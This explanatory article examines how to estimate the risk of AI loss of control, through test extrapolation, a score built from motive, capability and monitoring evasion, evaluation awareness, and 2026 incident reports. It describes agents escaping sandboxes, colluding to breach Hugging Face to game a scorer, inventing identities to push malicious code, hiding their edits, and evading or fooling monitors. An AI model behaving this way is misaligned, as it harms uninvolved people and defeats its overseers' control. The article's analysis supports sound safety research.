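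A second set of tests measured behavior closer to loss of control. The researchers wrote 100,000 different instructions for an AI assistant, such as telling it to work in sales or medicine, and gave it multiple-choice questions where one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instruction in the small test set made the model prefer the bad option, their forecasts of how many in the larger set would do so were off by a factor of about 11 on average. Such a rough forecast is still useful, because the small test alone would show no failures and give no estimate of how often they occur. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it has real tools.

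The largest deployments in the study were a thousand times the size of the test set, but the researchers deliberately drew both sets of queries from the same source, so they didn't study what happens when use differs from testing. The method also depends on the test set containing near misses. If failures come only from a kind of query that is missing from the test set, extrapolating from the ten worst test queries will miss them. The worst case would be a model that behaves perfectly until a particular opportunity arises.

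### A score for loss of control

Both approaches estimate how often one specified behaviour occurs, but loss of control would probably require several things to go wrong together. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried to combine measurements of these factors into one score in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). They borrowed the idea from criminology, where some theories explain crime by the combination of a motive, the ability to act and a lack of effective control.

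| Factor | Aspects measured | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, flattery | Does the model abandon a choice it made consistently once that choice threatens its survival? |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Can it copy its own files to another machine and start them there? |
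| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Does a second model accept its false explanation for a suspicious action? |

The 13 aspects involve 29 tests, each with a result between 0 and 1. The researchers average the results within each factor, then multiply the three averages because they think all three factors are necessary. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.05 for evasion, while another scores 0.5 on all three. The first has the higher average, 0.62 against 0.5, but its monitors would nearly always catch it. Multiplying gives the first model 0.04 and the second 0.125, which is a more sensible order.

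To check the score, Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an AI agent could misbehave over a long task, with 20 versions of each, for 400 cases in total. In one scenario, the agent has to train a classifier on a shared computer that is almost out of memory. It can redesign its program to use less memory, or it can shut down another agent's program and describe this to the monitor as routine housekeeping. In another, a customer support agent can trick a second agent into handing over its access credentials. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and got past the monitor, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4.1.

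### What the correlation predicts

Across all pairs of a model and a scenario, the correlation between the score and the failure rate was 0.57. A correlation of 1 means the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line trend. Squaring 0.57 gives about 0.32, so a straight line based on the score accounts for roughly a third of the variation in failure rates. The score is therefore a real but weak guide to how a particular model will do in a particular scenario.

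When the researchers averaged each model's results over all the scenarios, the correlation rose to 0.84, partly because averaging reduces noise. Each model faced only 20 versions of a scenario, and a model that truly fails 30% of the time could easily fail in 20% or 40% of them. But with only 13 models, the correlation is still uncertain. Even if the models' results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, and they may not be independent, because five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

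These results support using the score to decide which models to examine first, but not treating it as a probability. Dividing every failure rate by a thousand would leave the correlation the same, so a high correlation is compatible with frequent failures or very rare ones. Even in the simulations, the score doesn't match the failure rate. The models' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, while one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 32% of the cases.

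Some of the score's components also make little sense as probabilities. One of the curiosity tests counts how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, which most users would want. Another component is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Averaging such results and multiplying the averages gives an index, like a credit score, and the level at which it becomes worrying is unknown. Huang and colleagues describe the current scores as below a substantial level, but a model that scored 0.55 on every factor would get an overall score of only 0.17.

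The simulations are also not a fully independent check on the score. The team built each scenario around one aspect from each factor, so the score and the failure rate partly measure the same abilities in similar settings. The scenarios also put the models under heavy pressure. In one, the agent has standing instructions to keep a hidden copy of some malware, so a "failure" is partly a matter of following instructions. The failure rates therefore can't be used as rates for ordinary use, where harmful behaviour depends on what users ask for and what the agent can access.

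The differences between models are more informative than the totals. GPT-5.2 failed relatively rarely. Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities but failed more often, mainly because it was more likely to evade its monitor. Three Qwen models had stronger misaligned motives when they reasoned at length before answering than when they answered directly. In one of them, the motive score rose from 0.29 to 0.39. These comparisons suggest that danger does not simply rise with capability, and that separate factors are therefore needed.

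The separate scores also helped the researchers choose a remedy. They trained Qwen3.5-27B against its three worst motives, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Training against all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but harmed the model's general abilities more. Combining the targeted training with a warning to the monitor about the model's most common ways of evading it lowered the rate to 22%. These results support the framework better than the correlation does, because a developer can act on them without knowing the probability of disaster.

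### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that during an experimental training run, the share of test cases in which the model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested.

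Later models are good at recognising tests when asked to. Huang and colleagues asked 13 models to work out whether they were in training, testing or use, and to find monitoring programs among the files around them. The models scored 0.71 on average. This score isn't comparable with the 20.6% figure, because answering a direct question is easier than raising the subject unprompted.

Recognising a test doesn't always lead a model to change its behaviour. The same 13 models averaged only 0.18 for hiding their abilities and 0.21 for sabotaging a monitor, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness of being tested but little tendency to act on it. But the tests for hidden abilities compare a model's answers when the prompt describes a monitored test with those when it describes real use. A model that recognised both as tests would answer the same way each time and get a low score, even if it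 was hiding its abilities.

The size of the bias depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises tests at random. The measured rate is 0.98% if it recognises 2% of tests, 0.79% if it recognises 20.6%, and 0.1% if it recognises 90%. A developer who saw the rate fall from 0.98% to 0.79% during training might conclude that the model had become a fifth safer, although its behaviour in real use hadn't changed.

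Recognition distorts the estimate more when it isn't random. Tests for serious misbehaviour often contain an unusual temptation, such as an unguarded password, and the model may recognise the test because of it. Suppose a model completes 10,000 runs without a failure but recognises 2,060 of them as tests. Those runs are missing data, like the answers of people who didn't respond to the AI Impacts survey, because the tester doesn't know what the model would have done had it not recognised them. If it would have misbehaved in all of them, the true rate is over 20%, nearly 700 times the bound of 3 in 10,000. That assumption is extreme, but the clean record doesn't rule it out, and neither would more runs of the same kind.

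A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and testers can't correct for this just by discarding the runs in which it mentions one, since it may recognise others without writing anything down. The measured rate of misbehaviour can also be too high, because a model that takes a contrived scenario for a game may do things it wouldn't do to a real company. A low rate is more dangerous to trust, though, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested can produce the same result as one that also behaves well outside tests.

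## What incidents can show about the rate of failure

In several tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents targeted real companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests. Insurers and engineers calculate accident rates by dividing the number of accidents by the number of opportunities for one. Researchers can try the same for AI agents that act outside their authorisation, but the resulting rate is very different from a probability of losing control.

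### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

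OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research study the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

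Many of these agents had tasks with no legitimate solution, a flaw that affects an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks in this test. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. They based their plan on the mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had set up no such check.

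These counts give several rates, depending on which agents are included. About 58% of the agents that exchanged messages joined the attack, as did over 90% of those that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, for example, only 2% of them took part. The agents influenced each other, so none of these rates is the probability that an agent attacks someone. One agent found working passwords and later a way in, and hundreds followed within hours. The incident is therefore closer to one event than to 700 independent ones, and a repeat might involve no agents or several thousand.

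### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident later that month for which a failure rate is easier to calculate, because its *Incident Report* (2026) states how many runs it covers. Seven models did 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, and in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

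Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 14%. The rate also varied widely between the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
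| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 14% |

The 8% partly reflects how many runs AISI gave each model. If every run had used Mythos 5, the rate would have been closer to 21%.

The intervals are also too narrow because the runs weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs contain only as much information as 41 independent ones, the interval for all seven models widens to about 3% to 21%.

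Even a perfectly measured rate would apply only to these models under these conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits.

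The rate for a commercial product depends on what share of runs like these ten the filters would have stopped. If they would have stopped nine in ten, the rate falls to 0.8%, and if 999 in 1,000, it falls to 0.008%. The test can't distinguish these cases because the filters were off throughout. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It also isn't sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so some may have acted as they did because they thought everything was part of the exercise.

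### Counting the runs that went right

AISI published these 122 runs because some of them went wrong. A laboratory whose agents behave well for 2,000 runs has much less reason to publish the result. If those runs were comparable to AISI's, combining the two sets would lower the failure rate from 8% to about 0.5%. To estimate a rate from incidents, analysts therefore need to know how many comparable runs had none.

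OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, which produced one such count. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, in three incidents, had led to unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about 4 runs per 100,000. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high.

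Anthropic's tests were not necessarily 1,900 times safer, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Even the attack on the software project would not have counted by Anthropic's standard. The two sets of runs also differed in their tasks, their models and how easily an agent could get online.

The most useful denominator is the number of runs in which an agent had a difficult goal, the tools to misbehave and a route to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a later search found four models that had reached the open internet, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Even if ten runs had gone wrong, that would be only one in 48 million of the transcripts searched. But a conversation in which the model has no tools and no route to the internet can't produce this kind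 of incident, so it shouldn't be counted.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that a group of OpenAI agents took over an obscure German programming wiki and used it for about six weeks to share answers and ways of evading restrictions. Outside researchers discovered this only months later. A count of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and it depends on how hard people look.

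### From near miss to accident

Even with a complete count of incidents and comparable runs, analysts would need to know how likely a contained incident is to become one that nobody can contain. Nuclear regulators estimate an equivalent probability through accident-precursor analysis.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its accident precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that would have led to severe damage to a reactor core if other things had also failed. NRC staff enter the failures that happened into a risk model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed.

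For example, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The second generator works, so the core isn't damaged. If the second generator fails 5% of the time, and operators then fail to restore power soon enough 10% of the time, the conditional probability of core damage was 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000, so this near miss would be a significant precursor.

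The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, of which 262 passed the threshold. Multiplying the number of events in each probability band by the band's lowest probability gives a lower bound on that band's contribution to the expected number of accidents.

| Conditional probability of core damage | Events | Minimum contribution |
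|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 3 | 0.300 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 0.0001 |

Three events, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, account for more than four-fifths of the total, while the 236 least serious ones add up to about 4%. A regulator who only counted near misses would learn very little about the risk, because almost all of it comes from a few events and each event has equal weight in a count.

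The same problem affects AI incidents. Suppose there are 20 a year, and each independently has a one in a million chance of becoming an uncontained loss of control. The annual risk is then one in 50,000. If each has a one in 100 chance instead, it is about 18%. The list of incidents could look the same in both cases.

Nobody currently knows which of these is closer to the truth. In AISI's most serious case, several more things would have had to go wrong: the maintainer accepting the code, other people installing it, and the agent using it to keep itself running on machines that AISI didn't control. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. A nuclear analyst could look up failure rates for equivalent safeguards, but no such rates exist for whether a volunteer will be suspicious of a stranger's code. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

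Unlike a reactor component, an AI agent can also look for another way around a safeguard that stops it. When members of the public challenged the agent's code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The chance that the next safeguard holds therefore depends on what the agent does after the previous one stops it, and a fixed failure rate doesn't account for that.

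The probability would also go out of date quickly. The researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 thought that existing systems couldn't cause a full loss of control. If they were right, the conditional probability for the July incidents was close to zero, however alarming the agents' behaviour. The probability might be much higher for a more capable model that behaved the same way. Reactors change more slowly than AI models, so an analysis of last year's near miss at a reactor is still useful this year.

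Experiments could supply part of the missing number. Researchers could rebuild an incident in a sealed environment, let the simulated maintainer accept the code, and record how far the agent goes. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish, among other things, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues put that question outside the scope of their review. However, a model might behave differently if it recognised the reconstruction as a test.

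### Warning levels instead of a probability

Intelligence agencies often have to watch for attacks whose probability they can't calculate. They list the events that would probably precede an attack, then look for evidence of them. This method is called indications and warning, and in February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology applied it to loss of control. The institute developed its version through interviews, two simulated crises, and four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers.

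An indicator is a kind of behaviour that could signal loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour. The Institute chose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of an unintended goal that happened to work in training, and gradual drift away from aligned behaviour. It then defined a scale of warning levels.

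| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several deployments or uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
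| 5 | Control mechanisms and corrections fail, with large-scale harm and few ways to contain it |

The Institute reports that all seven indicators have appeared somewhere, but also that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". Both can be true because one model may deceive and another may resist shutdown without any single system doing enough of these things at once to escape control.

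The scale lets a government decide in advance what to do at each level, without first agreeing on a probability. But the 2026 incidents are hard to place on it. AISI's worst case happened in a test, which suggests Level 1, but it also showed signs of Level 4: it combined deception, manipulation and unauthorised use of outside resources, and the agent tried to conceal what it had done. The Hugging Face incident also came from a test, and it caused measurable harm. The levels are based on the assumption that tests stay separate from the real world, which was not true in these cases.

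The number of known incidents can also change with how hard people look for them. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified all three incidents by the next day. A plot of incidents by the date they became public would show a surge in late July, partly because of this search through old records. Repeating the same test on each new model, with the same tools and safeguards, and comparing the rates would be a more reliable way to track change.

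### Early stages or ordinary security failures

Some people see the incidents as the early stages of losing control. AISI's agent created false identities to pressure a real person, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. AISI says it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents cooperated for days on something they knew to be out of bounds.

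Others see ordinary security failures. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had left the agents' internet access open, but given that access and with the filters off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". The Next Web likewise blames what happened at Anthropic on the supply chain for tests, not on four separate failures by models. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", a comparison that fits an agent that carries out a request by means its user never wanted.

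Most accounts of loss of control don't require malice, so its absence isn't very reassuring. Carlsmith's argument assumes only a system that finds power useful for its objective, and these agents sought passwords and access because these were useful for passing a test.

Whether people found and stopped the incidents matters more, and the record on this is mixed. AISI's general security monitoring caught its agent on the fourth day. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its own systems before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Many of the agents had stopped on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine why.

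OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the test, but those on call advised that it didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the weakness the agents had used, and it resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents began exploiting a different, previously unknown weakness. This is the strongest evidence that the incident wasn't purely a security failure, since fixing one weakness did little to stop agents that kept looking for others. However, OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

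The incidents should change someone's estimate more if they were much likelier in a world where people eventually lose control than in one where they don't. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability of losing control. She thinks incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if people eventually lose control, and a 60% chance if they don't, because careless testing would produce them either way. Her estimate should rise to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. If she had thought the incidents only 30% likely if people keep control, it would rise to 25%. Willison's reaction implies that the test conditions alone were enough reason to expect such incidents, and someone who thinks they were equally likely in both worlds should stay at 10%.

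## Developers' own risk ratings and the demand for numbers

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's incidents as a reason. OpenAI also uses verbal ratings rather than probabilities, sorting its models by how dangerous their capabilities are, with "Critical" as the top level.

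### How Anthropic reaches a rating

Anthropic began publishing these ratings in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also reported finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

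Anthropic's ratings concern the harm that could come from a model that people rely on heavily and that can reach sensitive systems, act on its own and hide what it is doing. Such a model might, for example, distort the results of safety research and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The ratings cover only the models Anthropic already has, under its current safeguards, and not whatever companies build in five years' time. Evan Hubinger could therefore help review the 2025 pilot report and later put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% without contradicting himself, since the two judgements are about different events.

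Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, shows how the company gets from evidence to a rating.

1. Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated very low.
2. Monitoring during training found nothing more worrying than it had with earlier models.
3. In two tests of whether a model can carry out a secret task without detection, Opus 5 did better than some recent models but worse than Mythos Preview.
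4. Opus 5 scored better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures of alignment. Inside the company, it tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, an early version that had lost access to a service tried to log back in by guessing common passwords.
5. The model often recognised tests. Anthropic used real company code and realistic sessions to reduce this, and thought it unlikely that the problem had undermined its conclusions.

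Anthropic concluded that the risk was no higher than it had been with Mythos Preview. Such a comparison can show that a new model is riskier than the last one, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier rating.

Anthropic soon had reason to doubt the record on earlier models. It had already identified three break-ins by 24 July, the date on the card. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which the first search missed. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, but Anthropic didn't know about it when it rated that model in February. The break-ins are weak evidence of bad intentions, because the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. They are better evidence that Anthropic can overlook serious behaviour for months, which matters because its ratings depend heavily on its monitoring not having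 found such behaviour.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, repeats the new rating and attributes it to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. Anthropic trusted its evidence less (epistemic uncertainty) but had not measured an increase in danger. The new rating predates Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released later in September.

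The fullest version of the reasoning is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, which rests on eight claims. One is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The other seven carry these grades:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities, so they could misbehave without detection | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
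| Models have severe, unknown misalignment that affects them in most situations | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations | Low |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in some situations | Likely |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from unknown misalignment that affects most situations | Somewhat likely |
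| Risk from people deliberately making a model misaligned | Low |

Anthropic gives four reasons for the "very unlikely" rating in the third row. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, and the details of the actual training, each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The combined rating is lower than any of the four individual ratings, which is reasonable if the reasons are independent.

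Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 50%. Either of the two stronger reasons alone would lower her estimate to 20%, and either of the weaker ones would lower it to 35%. If all four are independent, together they lower it to about 1.8%. But they all provide much less evidence if models can hide their misbehaviour. If there is a 10% chance that models hide it well enough to make all four reasons worthless, her estimate in that case is still 50%, and her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 6.6%.

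Much of the rest of the table therefore depends on the first row, and Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first among the report's limitations. Anthropic has since found, according to the September card, that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing covert tasks undetected and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and has left the rating at "low".

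Comparisons between models also depend on how well Anthropic measures capability. The August report covers an internal system called Model 2, which is only 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that this lead understates how much stronger Model 2 is.

### What probability "low" could mean

Anthropic gives no probability for "very low" in the Opus 5 card's section on alignment risk, or for "low" in the summary of the September card. Other institutions have put numbers on similar phrases, but the numbers differ greatly.

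| Phrase | Who defines it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | US intelligence agencies | 5% to 20% |
| Very unlikely | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 0% to 10% |
| Very rare (side effect) | European medicines regulators | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients |
| Extremely improbable (failure) | American and European aviation regulators | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, or less |

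Anthropic's grades could cover a similar range of probabilities. Suppose unknown misalignment that affects a model in most situations leads to catastrophe unless safeguards prevent it. If "very unlikely" has the climate panel's meaning, the probability of this misalignment could be as high as 10%. If "somewhat likely" to be prevented means 60%, safeguards fail 40% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe from this route alone could be as high as 4%. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000 instead, that risk is 0.004%. Someone who thinks 4% is intolerable and 0.004% is acceptable can't tell from the grades whether to worry.

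The word also has no unit. A 1% risk per model, per year, or over the whole period until Anthropic replaces its current models would add up to very different total risks.

### How much outside reviewers could see

Anthropic released the 2025 pilot report with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR. Anthropic gave both teams the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Both teams accepted the report's view of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

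METR had less information when it reviewed the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. But because of the veto, readers can't know whether a harsher review would have been published. METR expects the terms of future reviews to be different.

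Reviewers who see only a developer's account can find gaps in its reasoning but are unlikely to find an incident the developer missed. Anthropic came across the transcripts containing the January break-in while assembling records to share with METR. In this case, asking for the underlying records was evidently more useful than reviewing the argument again would have been.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the argument in a form that reviewers can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A typical one has a main claim, a description of where it applies, narrower claims that together support it, evidence for each of those, and an explanation of why the evidence supports them. Anthropic's August report has much of this structure, but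 calling a risk "low" doesn't establish that it is "acceptable", because someone still has to decide how much risk is too much.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, the company proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run continues.

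For example, the main claim might be that for the next two weeks, staff could quickly stop anything the model can do outside its training environment. The narrower claims might be that the model can't reach the internet, that staff would notice within an hour if it did, and that the shutdown procedure works. Failed attempts by security specialists to break out could support the first of these narrower claims, and unannounced drills could support the other two.

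A reviewer would then look for anything that undermines a claim. For example, OpenAI fixed the known hole in July, but that didn't support the claim that the agents couldn't get out, because they soon found another.

A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a finished product because the model keeps changing. Evidence from Monday's version may not apply to Friday's, so the case needs an expiry point, such as a score on a hacking test at which the run stops until someone reviews the case again.

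People can write a safety case without thinking hard about the danger. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the document was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A developer that has released many models without disaster could easily make the same assumption.

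### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it agree to analyse loss of control, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. But the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a company can satisfy this part of the Code without giving a number. The Code lists "moderate" and "critical" as examples of qualitative scores.

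California's SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will evade the control of its developer or user and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The damage threshold is close to the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues' scale moves from deviation to bounded loss of control. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing such risks and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model, but they don't have to give a probability.

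The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, that can count even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether this covers the summer's incidents, which happened in tests designed to provoke hacking rather than deception.

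In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it meets both sets of rules. The framework covers the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around its oversight. The internal cases matter because most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

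Aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this number from the accident record.

1. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours.
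3. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic. They describe this figure as arbitrary.
4. Dividing the allowance equally gives each failure one in a billion per hour.

Nobody can test that directly. By the 3/n rule, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and combine the rates. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

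The calculation can still be wrong. In Boeing's 737 Max, a flight-control function could act on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing hadn't classed a malfunction of that function as catastrophic. The function contributed to two crashes within five months, which killed 346 people. The crashes exposed the error, and regulators grounded the fleet.

The NRC uses its figure of one core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark for judging plants and changes to them, not as a legal limit written into each licence. Under international guidance, new plants should aim for one in 100,000. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of one in 10,000 would imply about two accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the industry had claimed a rate of one in a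 million, the chance of even one accident would have been only about 2%, and the three accidents would have refuted the claim.

These limits can be checked because manufacturers build many copies of the same parts, operators record how long they run, and investigators examine the accidents. AI developers could collect similar data for individual safeguards. They have no comparable record for loss of control as a whole, and each new model makes some of the old data obsolete.

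### Whether to make companies publish a probability

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. If companies published their estimates, outsiders could compare them and ask how each company reached its figure. Governments could also decide in advance how to respond if an estimate exceeded a certain level. Critics usually object that a number without data behind it gives false assurance.

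The Space Shuttle's history gives each side some support. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' figure was far too low, but it was much easier to challenge than a claim that the Shuttle was "very safe" would have been. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, pointed out that the figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

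But Feynman wrote this after seven people had died. He could also compare the number with the record of earlier rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. A critic who doubts an AI company's estimate of 1 in 100,000 has no such record. She can challenge the company's assumptions, but the company can keep defending them until a disaster happens.

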